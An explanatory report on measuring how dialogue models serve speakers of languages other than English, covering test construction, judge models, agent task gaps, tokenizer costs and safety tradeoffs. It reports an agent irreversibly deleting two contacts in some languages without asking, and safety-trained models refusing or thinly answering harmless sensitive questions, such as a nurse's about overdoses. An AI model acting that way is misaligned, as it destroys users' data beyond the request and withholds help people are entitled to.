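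A Russian speaker who worked from a description of the same conversation, without seeing the English wording, wrote it differently. In this version, the flat is in a complex called White Cherry, and the assistant ends by saying that it has booked the viewing. Both participants use the familiar form of "you", while the translation uses the formal one. English does not make this distinction, so a translator has to guess. Neither form suits every service, and a translated test cannot show which one Russian customers would expect. The native version is not fully adapted to Russian either, since its phone number still has a Californian area code.

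Some quality checks make the problem worse. *TOD-ProcBench* (2025) requires an automatic judge to confirm that each translated turn matches the English turn in tone and formality. This check catches careless translations, but it would also reject one that made a shop assistant more formal because customers in that country expect it.

Places and institutions cause similar problems. Hu and colleagues mention Turkish users asking a Turkish system about restaurants in Cambridge, and Arabic dialogues about postcodes, which they say Arabic-speaking countries do not use. A model could do well on such a test and still have no information about restaurants in Ankara.

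Translated tests may also overstate a model's ability. Majewska and colleagues trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, to recognize what a user wants, such as a one-way flight. Its training data was English dialogue machine-translated into Russian. On one set of dialogues, the model was right 48.3% of the time on professional translations and 40.3% of the time on versions Russian speakers had written from outlines. On a second set, the figures were 34.6% and 31.8%. Because the gap varies from eight points to less than three, and current models are far stronger than mBERT, these figures are not a sound basis for correcting current models' scores.

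### Writing from an outline

The more natural Russian conversation was written from an outline. Majewska and colleagues took dialogues from a collection of 20,000 in English and kept only an outline of each, which specified what every turn had to do and what information it had to contain. Simple rules turned the outline into instructions such as "Express the desire to search for one-way flights". A native speaker then wrote each turn freely and replaced the names with familiar ones, so that Seattle became Stavropol and American Airlines became the Russian airline S7.

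The outline method took about 15 seconds per turn, the same as translation. Fifteen Russian speakers then compared five pairs of excerpts each, and in 80% of the 75 comparisons they found the outline version more natural. When they rated whole dialogues separately, they scored the assistant's fluency about equally under both methods, but their ratings differed on how naturally the user spoke and how familiar the names were.

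Hu and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale to make Multi3WOZ, which adds Arabic, French and Turkish to an English dataset. They adapted the database behind each language as well, so that a restaurant in a Turkish conversation matches an entry the system can look up. The validation and test sets took more than 300 hours of work per language. Together they contain 1,720 dialogues in each language, so one dialogue took at least

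300 × 60 / 1,720 ≈ 10.5 minutes.

At ten minutes per dialogue, 100 test dialogues take about 17 hours of a native speaker's time per language, which is within reach of many university projects.

Outlines free the wording of a dialogue from English, but its situations can still be tied to the source culture. Majewska and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios, such as making a public money transfer, are much less likely in some cultures than in others.

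*Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (Vasselli, Kardinata et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o in place of a native writer. In one example, the model reduces a waiter's remark that the restaurant is famous for its Cuervo Gold margaritas to a bare plan, replaces the margarita with a Negroni for an Italian audience, and writes a new Italian sentence from the plan. Human evaluators in Italian, German and Chinese rated the results above both professional and machine translation for cultural relevance and coherence.

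GPT-4o's substitutions were less reliable when they required detailed local knowledge. In Indonesian, all 66 city names were right, but only 17 of 26 musical artists were. In Swahili, it left unchanged about 30% of the details that native speakers had replaced. A test written by GPT-4o may also favour models that write like GPT-4o, so native speakers should at least edit it.

### Generating conversations natively

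MEDAL, by Mendonça and colleagues, generates conversations in each language instead of translating them from an English original. One language model plays a user from a given country and talks to the chatbot under test, while another model checks the user's turns. The simulated user receives its instructions in English but adapts the scene and writes in the target language. In one of the paper's examples, a Portuguese conversation about "funk" concerns funk carioca, a Brazilian genre, while the English one concerns American music of the 1960s.

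The study generated 38,400 dialogues with eight openly available chatbots and kept 35,927 after removing those in which the simulated user malfunctioned, usually by behaving like the chatbot. Annotators read 600 of the dialogues and rated the simulated user's human likeness 4 or 5 out of 5 in 98% of them. The chatbots generally did best in English. Qwen models were weak in German, where many of their answers contained Chinese or English words. All eight chatbots were small or medium-sized models from 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any chatbot.

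However, simulated users are cooperative and rarely complain, while a real customer who finds the assistant rude may say so or leave. They may also portray Portuguese people stereotypically. Real conversations would solve both problems, but they are expensive to collect and may contain private information.

| Dataset | Languages | Dialogues | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| COD (Majewska and colleagues) | Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Swahili | 194 per language | Native speakers, from outlines |
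| Multi3WOZ (Hu and colleagues) | Arabic, English, French, Turkish | 9,160 per language | Native speakers, from outlines; English from an existing dataset |
| MEDAL (Mendonça and colleagues) | Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish | 35,927 in total | Language models |

For a small group, outlines are usually the best use of native speakers' time. They take about as long as translation and still give every language the same tasks. Native generation is better for finding unexpected faults, but the conversations may differ between languages, which makes a fair comparison harder. Translation is adequate for testing facts or calculations if a fluent speaker corrects the translated text.

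### Adding speech

A test of spoken dialogue also has to cover accents and speech recognition errors. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) introduced HealthDial, a set of 6,000 conversations about health, with 1,500 each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. It contains 163 hours of speech from 93 native speakers of different regional varieties. The speakers improvised from outlines instead of reading a script, and the answers draw on pages from the World Health Organization.

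The best speech recognizer tested got 1% of characters wrong in English and Spanish, 7% in Arabic and 14% in Chinese. In a separate test, models had to find the passages that answered a written question. The best model found 75.7% of them in English, 71.8% in Spanish, 70.6% in Chinese and 65.9% in Arabic. A developer who tested only speech recognition would have concluded that Spanish speakers get the same service as English speakers.

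HealthDial reviewed 10% of its conversations. Nobody on the team could read Arabic or Spanish well enough to check the conversations in those languages directly, so the team translated them into English, which would have hidden an odd form of address or a stilted phrase. Health professionals have not validated the content, and the dataset does not adapt the advice to local practice.

Synthetic voices are cheaper than recordings, but if the English test uses human speech and the Korean one uses a synthetic voice, a lower Korean score may be due to the voice. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), which compares English with nine other languages, adds a synthetic-voice version of the English conversations to address this.

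### Checking the judges

Hiring people to judge thousands of answers in ten languages is too expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. Researchers have rarely studied this practice outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention automatic judges in their titles or abstracts, but only 33 that used them to evaluate multilingual or low-resource work. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and according to the survey, such judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

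A judge model can apply English standards because its developers trained it on English preferences or because its instructions describe a good reply in English terms. The human ratings used to check it may also come from English speakers. In *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023) took 250 English replies that people had already rated, had them translated into six languages and kept the original ratings. They told the editors of the translations to preserve any faults so that bad replies would remain bad.

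That is reasonable for the two qualities they studied, whether a reply is understandable and whether it takes account of what came before, but it would be a mistake for warmth or politeness. Razumovskaia, Glavaš and colleagues (2021), in *Crossing the Conversational Chasm*, warn that a reply that is appropriate in English-speaking countries can seem impolite or even aggressive elsewhere. A judge that has learned English speakers' preferences will score well when tested against English speakers' ratings, even if it misjudges what is polite elsewhere.

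For MEDAL, annotators marked faults in 100 dialogues in each of the six languages, and the researchers compared their marks with those of judges including GPT-5 and o3. The judges recognized faultless conversations about as well as people did. They were much worse at noticing a lack of empathy or common sense, where even the best scored below 0.4 on a measure called F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of the judge's alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real faults that it finds:

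F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose that native speakers find 10 cold or tactless conversations among 100. The judge also flags 10, but only four of them are the same. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. Yet the judge agrees with the native speakers on 88 conversations, because both flag the same four and pass the same 84. A developer who reports only "88% agreement with humans" hides that the judge missed six of the 10 faulty conversations.

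DeepSeek-V3 was a noticeably weaker judge in Spanish and French than in the other languages, but German and Spanish had only one annotator each, so comparisons between languages are tentative. Newer models may judge better, but they still need to be checked. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that, for each language, developers must validate both the judge and the way they prompt it.

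About 100 conversations per language are enough for a first check. Two native speakers should mark each one independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. How often the two agree indicates how well anyone could be expected to do. The sample has to include many conversations that the judge passed, or the check cannot find the faults that the judge missed. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in MEDAL, where they chose many of the dialogues because GPT-4.1 had flagged a problem. If the judge finds a much smaller share of the real faults in Turkish than in English, its Turkish scores are too high and people should judge the Turkish conversations instead.

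A developer can also test the judge directly for a bias toward English conventions by giving it pairs like the two Russian conversations about the flat. If native speakers prefer the conversation originally written in Russian and the judge consistently picks the translation, the judge is not applying their standards.

Razumovskaia and colleagues point out that people in different cultures may perceive or report satisfaction differently, so a human rating of 4 out of 5 in Japan may not mean the same as a 4 in Brazil. It is safer to have the same people compare two models in one language, or to ask raters whether a specific fault is present.

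### Translating there and back

An automatic judge is more dependable when it has to read only English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) applies this idea. A model translates an English text through four other languages in turn and back into English, and a judge compares the result with the original. One chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. The researchers sent each of 200 texts through eight such chains, for 1,600 tests in all. The judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A score of 80 or more passes.

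They argue that developers' usual multilingual benchmarks measure mathematics and knowledge rather than language ability. MT-AIME24 consists of competition mathematics problems translated from English, and INCLUDE asks multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge. Across six versions of three models, the MT-AIME24 ranking closely followed the ranking on an English mathematics test (a correlation of 0.94), and the INCLUDE ranking followed the ranking on an English knowledge test (0.83). Neither matched users' ratings of the models' multilingual answers on the comparison site LMArena (−0.09 and −0.26). Round-trip translation had a correlation of 0.94 with those ratings.

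One Qwen model failed some of the mathematics problems in French, Russian and Thai, but each time it had understood the question and then reasoned badly. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English. Such benchmarks can still reveal that a model fails to understand a language, but they are a poor test of how well it writes, because the answer is only a number or a letter.

The table shows the percentage of texts that passed, for five of the 22 model versions tested.

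| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |

The first four models perform similarly on well-resourced languages, except that Gemini leads, but very differently on the others. A developer who chose between Gemma and GLM-5 using only the first column would not know that one passes nearly twice as often as the other in the last column.

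These are scores for chains, not for languages. A text in the Swahili chain goes through five translations, and errors accumulate. If each step preserved the meaning 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

of the time, which is Gemini's score. A single very weak language could also produce a low score, and the test cannot identify it. The low-resource column is itself an average of two chains, and Gemma's 32.0% combines 60.0% on one with 4.0% on the other.

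Translating back into English can also hide faults. The formal and familiar forms of "you" in Russian both come back as "you", so the test cannot detect when the wrong one was used. Skorobogat and colleagues tried 480 harder cases, with idioms and changes of register, and found that the models ranked in much the same order. They also noticed that stronger models often kept an awkward phrase in the final English instead of repairing it, which leaves that fault visible but does not help with distinctions that English lacks.

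The agreement with user ratings is encouraging but rests on six model versions and seven well-resourced languages, so it does not show what Guarani speakers would think of the answers. Round-trip translation is best used as a low-effort first screen. A model that loses the meaning of a paragraph when translating it into Amharic and back is unlikely to be a good Amharic assistant, but one that keeps the meaning still needs to be tested with Amharic speakers. For dialogue models, the results on informal text are the most worrying. Slang and casual writing passed only 30.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% for texts that tested plain meaning.

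### Reporting the worst language as well as the average

Developers usually summarize a multilingual test with an average, which can hide a serious failure. Yong and colleagues showed this with harmlessness scores that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 for four early models in up to ten languages. Yong and colleagues added a worst-language score, which is a model's lowest score in any tested language.

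| Model | English | Average | Lowest | Language of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.56 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.17 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 77.53 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.32 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average safety score, but PaLM-2 is safer in its worst language than ChatGPT is in its own. Vicuna is second only to ChatGPT in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have had no warning of its score of 18.4 in Bengali. A developer who saw only its average of 69.32 would probably think the model was mediocre and miss that it is dangerous in a particular language.

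Averages also depend on which languages are missing. Vicuna scored lowest in Arabic, Bengali and Hindi, and Llama 2 has no scores for the first two. Across the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna averages 78.9 and overtakes Llama 2, despite scoring 36.8 in Hindi.

The worst-language score depends just as much on which languages are tested. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's lowest score would be 79.0, and ChatGPT would beat PaLM-2 on both measures. Adding a language can lower a model's worst score but never raise it, so developers who test many languages can look worse than those who test only a few easy ones. Worst-language scores are comparable only between models given the same test in the same languages.

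Chance matters too. Suppose a model would pass exactly 80% of conversations in each of ten languages, and the developer tests 100 conversations per language. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores would typically be about 74%, although the model is equally good in all ten. Before announcing that a language is badly served, the developer should test it again with new conversations.

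The apparent gap between languages also depends on the unit of scoring. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* reports both the share of criteria a model meets and the share of conversations in which it meets all of them. If a conversation has four independent criteria and the model meets each 90% of the time in English and 80% in Thai, the gap by criterion is 10 points. But the model meets all four criteria in 66% of English conversations and 41% of Thai ones, a gap of 25 points. The gap by conversation is closer to what a customer experiences, because one wrong detail makes a booking wrong.

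A report should give the score for every language and the number of conversations it is based on, and show the lowest score next to the average. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), a test of voice assistants, plots each system's average with the range from its worst language to its best, which takes no more space than plotting the average alone.

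## Measuring how much worse other speakers are served

The leading dialogue models of late 2026 answer exam questions in widely spoken languages almost as well as in English, and the best come close even in Yoruba. They complete noticeably fewer multi-step tasks in other languages than in English, even in well-resourced languages such as German and Japanese. The same text can also cost several times as much to process in one language as in another, and safeguards protect speakers of some languages less than others.

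All these gaps come from models trained mostly on English but also on other languages, so a failure in Hindi is only indirect evidence about English-only training. A model tuned on English alone may well do worse, as Llama 2 did when it switched to English, but the tests below do not measure how much worse.

### Exam questions

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores on a multiple-choice exam in 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table compares some of these figures with those Anthropic gave in October 2025 for Claude Opus 4, then the best model listed.

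| Language | Opus 4 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Opus 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 87.0 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

The best Yoruba score rose by 19.6 points in about a year, but the test also changed. Claude Opus 4's score comes from a professionally translated version of MMLU, an English exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. The newer models' scores come from Global-MMLU, which extends the same exam to 42 languages, and were measured at maximum reasoning effort. Some of the rise may therefore come from the translations or the settings.

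Most of the improvement is probably real. In Yoruba, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper Haiku line went from 46.1% with Haiku 3.5 to 87.0% with Haiku 5.5, which is higher than any model on the 2025 list. A new set of translations could hardly explain a rise of 41 points.

Percentages of an English score make the remaining gap look smaller than it may feel to a user. Suppose that a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in English. At 98.5% of that score, it gets

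90% × 0.985 ≈ 88.7%

right in Yoruba, so its error rate goes from 10% to 11.3%. With Haiku's 87.0%, it would get 78.3% right and make more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English. A developer who picks the cheaper model to save money may thus bring back a gap that the most expensive one has nearly closed.

Anthropic also excluded up to 1.7% of questions from the scores, because safety filters blocked them or the model did not answer, and exclusions on that scale could account for Fable's remaining 1.5-point gap in Yoruba. The list of languages ends with Yoruba, which has a Wikipedia, professional translators and a place in most multilingual tests. The results offer no evidence about Wolof or Guarani.

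### Multi-step tasks

Many assistants now also act as agents, meaning that they use software tools to carry out a user's request, for example by reading emails and then changing a calendar. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) point out in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* that developers rarely test their agents outside English except on exam questions, and that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 gives no multilingual results.

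A team at Meta took an English test set in which an agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone, and machine-translated it into ten languages: French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They translated the contents of the apps as well as the requests, so a Turkish user has emails in Turkish. A program compares the changes the agent makes on the phone with the changes it should have made, and a judge model checks any free text. The agent gets three attempts at each task and passes if at least one succeeds.

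| Agent | English | Average of the ten | Gap in points | Average as % of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 86 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 67 |

Every agent did worse in other languages than in English. Gemini had the smallest gap in points, partly because it solved the fewest English tasks of the three proprietary models. Claude solved more tasks in the other languages than any competitor did in English, so a Turkish company may gain more from switching models than from waiting for its current one to improve in Turkish.

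The last column uses the same scale as Anthropic's exam scores, which are much higher. Anthropic's tables cover nine of the ten languages (all but Turkish). In those nine, Claude Opus 4 scored between 96% and 98%, and Opus 5.5 scored at least 99%. Opus 4.7 was released between the two, so its exam scores would presumably fall between theirs, but it reached only 89% on the phone tasks.

This is partly because an exam question needs one correct choice from a short list, while an agent has to get a whole sequence of steps right. Small differences in accuracy therefore add up, as they do when a conversation has to meet several criteria at once. If the steps were independent, an agent that got 99% of them right in English and 98% in Hindi would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks in English and 82% in Hindi.

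The agents also failed in ways that an exam does not test. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi made errors with quantities and categories, such as putting the wrong people in a calendar event, about as often in every language. Nearly all the extra failures outside English came from making too many or too few changes on the phone and from writing unsatisfactory replies. These three agents also spent more of their effort looking things up and less acting than they did in English.

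One task asked the agent to "delete my contact from the US" when the phone held two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two, and Claude asked which one the user meant. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian do not have to mark the singular, and in those languages Claude deleted both contacts, which the user cannot undo. Caciolai and colleagues classify this as a translation fault because the translation dropped a clue in the English. But a real Indonesian user could easily write the same sentence and would lose the same two contacts.

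Claude was also less consistent outside English. Its gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 points on a single attempt, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Claude can therefore solve many of these tasks in Japanese, but Japanese speakers have less reason to trust it to do so. Extra attempts helped most of the other agents little, because they failed the same tasks every time.

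Part of the gap comes from the test itself. Caciolai and colleagues automatically classified Claude's failures by cause and attributed 55% of the gap to Claude, 35% to bad translations and 10% to the grading. Five people checked 140 of these classifications and agreed with 91%. If the same proportions hold for the single-attempt gap, Claude's own mistakes account for about 7.8 of the 14.0 points. Bad translations accounted for 59% of the failures on tasks that Claude never solved in the other language, while Claude's own mistakes accounted for 75% of the failures on tasks it solved only sometimes.

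Larger models may not remove the problem. Across four sizes of an earlier Qwen generation, the gap between English and the other languages on a single attempt grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. English scores also rose, and the reported averages imply that performance in the other languages went from about 55% of the English level to about 60%. The larger model therefore serves Hindi speakers better than the smaller one does, but whether it is more equal depends on whether one measures the gap in points or in proportion to English.

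The ten languages are all fairly well resourced, and the researchers expect wider gaps in others.

### The price of a message

A model that answered equally well in every language could still cost more to use in some of them. Developers who build on a commercial model usually pay for each token they send and each token the model writes. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary derived from a large text collection. Letter sequences that were common in that collection get their own tokens. If the collection was mostly English, a common English word is one token, while a word in a rare script may be split into single characters or even parts of characters.

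Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured the effect on 2,009 sentences that translators had put into Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens the translations need for each token in the English version. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
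|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

These ratios translate directly into money. Take a customer-support chat that, in English, uses 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the chat costs

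(800 × 2.50 + 400 × 10) / 1,000,000 = $0.006.

The same chat costs $0.006 × 1.82 ≈ $0.011 in Marathi and $0.006 × 5.01 ≈ $0.030 in Odia. For 100,000 chats a month, Arimbur and colleagues estimate the bill at 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia.

The cost comparison is based on an assumed chat length and on the assumption that support conversations split into tokens in the same way as the test sentences. Many developers also send long English instructions with every message, which cost the same whatever language the customer writes in and so narrow the gap. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of language. The same 100,000 chats would cost about 5,100 rupees in Odia on Sarvam 105B, less than a tenth of the English price on GPT-4o. The comparison does not account for the quality of the answers.

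Prices per token can also mislead comparisons between companies. Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that the current Claude tokenizer splits a collection of English news into 84,000 tokens, while most others produce between 52,000 and 54,000. Two models with the same price per token may therefore cost very different amounts to use on the same English article. Developers should compare the cost of processing the same document with each model, in each language they serve.

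Poorer languages do not always need more tokens than richer ones. French needs between 31% and 58% more tokens than English on the seven current tokenizers that Serval measured. Chinese ranges from 5% fewer than English to 40% more, and it needs fewer than French on six of the seven. Part of the difference between French and English comes from the length of the text, because the French translations contained 18% more characters. The alphabet does not fully explain the differences either, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still needs between 1.8 and 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokenizer in the Indian study.

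Languages with their own scripts and little text online need the most extra tokens. Among 20 African languages, Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found a median of 1.88 times the English token count on the GPT-5 tokenizer, with 7.4 times for Amharic and 8.9 times for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead and got 6.8 for Amharic, so that result does not depend much on the text. The result for Yoruba does depend on the text, since Câmara got 3.1 but cites a figure of 2.4 on computer-science lessons from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026). Câmara, Serval and the Indian team are all developing their own tokenizers and so have an interest in the problem, but anyone can repeat most of these counts with free software.

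Speakers of a language that needs more tokens also wait longer for answers and reach the model's length limit sooner. A model writes one token at a time, so if every token takes equally long, an Amharic answer takes 7.4 times as long as the same answer in English. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is also measured in tokens. By Somide's measure, it holds about 11% as much conversation in N'Ko as in English, so the model loses the beginning of an N'Ko conversation that much earlier. In Meta's test of agents, up to 44% of the Hindi attempts by some openly available models broke off because they filled the initial window, and the researchers had to score them again with a larger one.

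In long conversations, the gap in cost between languages can grow larger than the gap in token counts. Many programs send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and Google doubles its price for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation reaches that threshold at turn 29 and its English equivalent at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one, though French needs only 1.41 times as many tokens.

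*The Token Tax* (2025) goes further and argues that a language that needs twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on. This is too simple, because only one part of the calculation, in which a model relates every token to every other, grows with the square of the length. For that reason, Serval draws no conclusions about energy or delay from token counts.

Newer tokenizers have removed much of the extra token count for widely spoken languages, as the Hindi and Marathi rows show. They have also weakened the incentive to type Indian languages in Latin letters. On GPT-4's tokenizer, doing so took only about a quarter to a half as many tokens as using the language's own script. On GPT-4o's, the two take about the same number for most of the languages tested, though Punjabi still takes 30% fewer in Latin letters. The remaining gap between languages depends largely on what developers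 choose to put in the vocabulary. Santali, for example, needs 13.7 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but 1.8 times as many on Sarvam's model. Openly available models from other developers often need more tokens than the commercial ones. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* reports that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so a school that runs a free model on its own computers to save money loses speed and room for text.

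### Safeguards and manner

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, or answer them less fully. A user can therefore be served worse through weaker protection or less helpful answers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both in English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. They compared four openly available models with less guarded counterparts, so that a model's general weakness in Korean, for example, would affect both sides of the comparison.

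One study measured lost helpfulness by asking two models, one less guarded than the other, harmless questions that sound sensitive and having a judge model choose the more helpful answer. It defines the safety cost as the share of comparisons that the less guarded model wins. If that model wins 40% of the time in English and 50% in Thai, the safety cost of the same training is 10 points higher for Thai speakers.

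Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most other languages than in English, and many also had weaker protection. In Chinese, it improved protection about as much as in English but usually reduced helpfulness more. The Qwen3 model lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards were less active there. Refusals explained much of the loss on questions closest to the border of what is safe. On other questions, the guarded and unguarded models both usually answered, but the guarded one gave less detail and fewer practical steps.

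The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and another model translated the questions, so the figures may not apply to today's commercial assistants. The comparison is still useful because tests usually check only whether a model refuses the requests it should. A model that refuses every harmful request in Vietnamese may also refuse a nurse's question about overdoses, or answer it with little detail.

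A model's manner also varies with the language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, draws on a sample of 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages most used with Claude. In each, the user had asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice or feedback. A Claude model marked which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the researchers reduced these values to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

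Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often joked and praised the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most cautious and thorough in English, and most deferential and brief in Arabic. Anthropic gives the example that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could show Claude the same business plan and form different opinions of its quality.

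This variation is harder to call a gap in service. Hindi speakers may expect more warmth from an adviser, and a model that was equally blunt in every language would apply one culture's manners to all of them. But a Hindi speaker whose plan has a serious flaw needs to hear about it as much as a Russian speaker does. Anthropic does not know how much of the variation users want, or what causes it. It raises the possibility that training a model to express consistent values works better in languages with plenty of data. If so, the model's behavior in English is the closest to what the company intended.

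The measurement is rough. The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the remaining variation between conversations, and that the labels were assigned by a Claude model, from the same family under study. Anthropic checked whether the model labelled some languages differently but could not fully rule this out. If it labelled ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth, that would produce part of the same pattern.

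### Data share and performance

Models generally do better in languages with more text online, but it is hard to say how much of the difference the amount of text explains. The most direct recent evidence is in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 14 African languages by the amount of text in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages for training models, and by GPT-4o's performance relative to English. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. GPT-4o did best on both tasks in Swahili, which had the most text, and Wolof was among its weakest languages.

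Azime and colleagues urge caution because the sample is only fourteen languages. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the translation result is about 0.17 to 0.87, so the link could be anything from weak to very strong. The range for topics, about 0.58 to 0.95, is more convincing. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the relationship may be weaker in current ones, where the gap on exams is smaller.

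The exceptions suggest that the tokenizer and flaws in the tests may also affect scores. In the same report, Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but translated into Amharic much less well. Azime and colleagues suspect the tokenizer, which has to break the Amharic script into many pieces. According to Serval's summary of *The Token Tax*, which covered 16 African languages, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. This does not prove that the tokenizer is the cause, because a language with little text online tends to get both a poor vocabulary and little training. Translation results were also poor for Yoruba, which the researchers attributed partly to known errors in the test.

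The experiments on choosing training languages are better evidence that data affects performance, because the researchers changed the data and kept the model the same. Dobler and colleagues found that training on Swahili problems improved performance in Swahili far more than training on English ones did, while for French the difference was small. The correlation across African languages fits these results, but on its own it could also reflect how similar the languages are or how carefully the tests were built.

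Some languages have much more text available than others. Azime and colleagues found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, which excludes English, while Russian makes up 13.3%. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and that languages of low- and middle-income countries have few, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers.

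### Language and the use of AI

The World Bank infers from that imbalance that models are least useful where other sources of knowledge are hardest to reach. This is plausible, but its article gives no figures on how many people use AI in each language. Such figures would not be enough to confirm the inference, because people who speak low-resource languages also tend to have lower incomes and worse internet connections, either of which could keep them from using a chatbot.

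Two invented countries show how misleading a simple comparison can be. In the first, 30% of people use a chatbot and 90% are online. In the second, where most people speak a low-resource language, 10% use one and 40% are online. The difference is 20 points among all residents. Among people who are online, it is

30 / 90 − 10 / 40 ≈ 33% − 25% = 8 points.

Internet access accounted for more than half of the apparent effect of language. Income, schooling and the price of mobile data might explain some or all of the remaining eight points.

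A fairer comparison would follow people in the same region with similar incomes and internet connections. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign farmers in northern Nigeria to a Hausa or English version of the same assistant. If a larger share of the Hausa group were still using it after three months, language would be the likely reason. The result would apply only to that assistant and might change as the model's Hausa improved.

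Low income can add to the disadvantage of language. Providers of commercial models charge in dollars, and Somide includes the exchange rate in his estimates for Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa because a falling local currency raises the price further. An Ethiopian clinic that serves patients in Amharic would pay for 7.4 times as many tokens as an English-speaking one, probably out of a much smaller budget. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research puts the extra cost of using the same model in emerging markets at up to 17 times, according to Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026).

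According to OpenAI, over half of ChatGPT's users write mainly in a language other than English, and use is growing fastest in Africa and Asia. Worse service has therefore not kept people away altogether, but these figures don't show how many more would come if the service were equal. Usage counts also miss people who have switched languages. A Yoruba speaker who gets poor answers in Yoruba and starts writing in English is counted like any other user of English.

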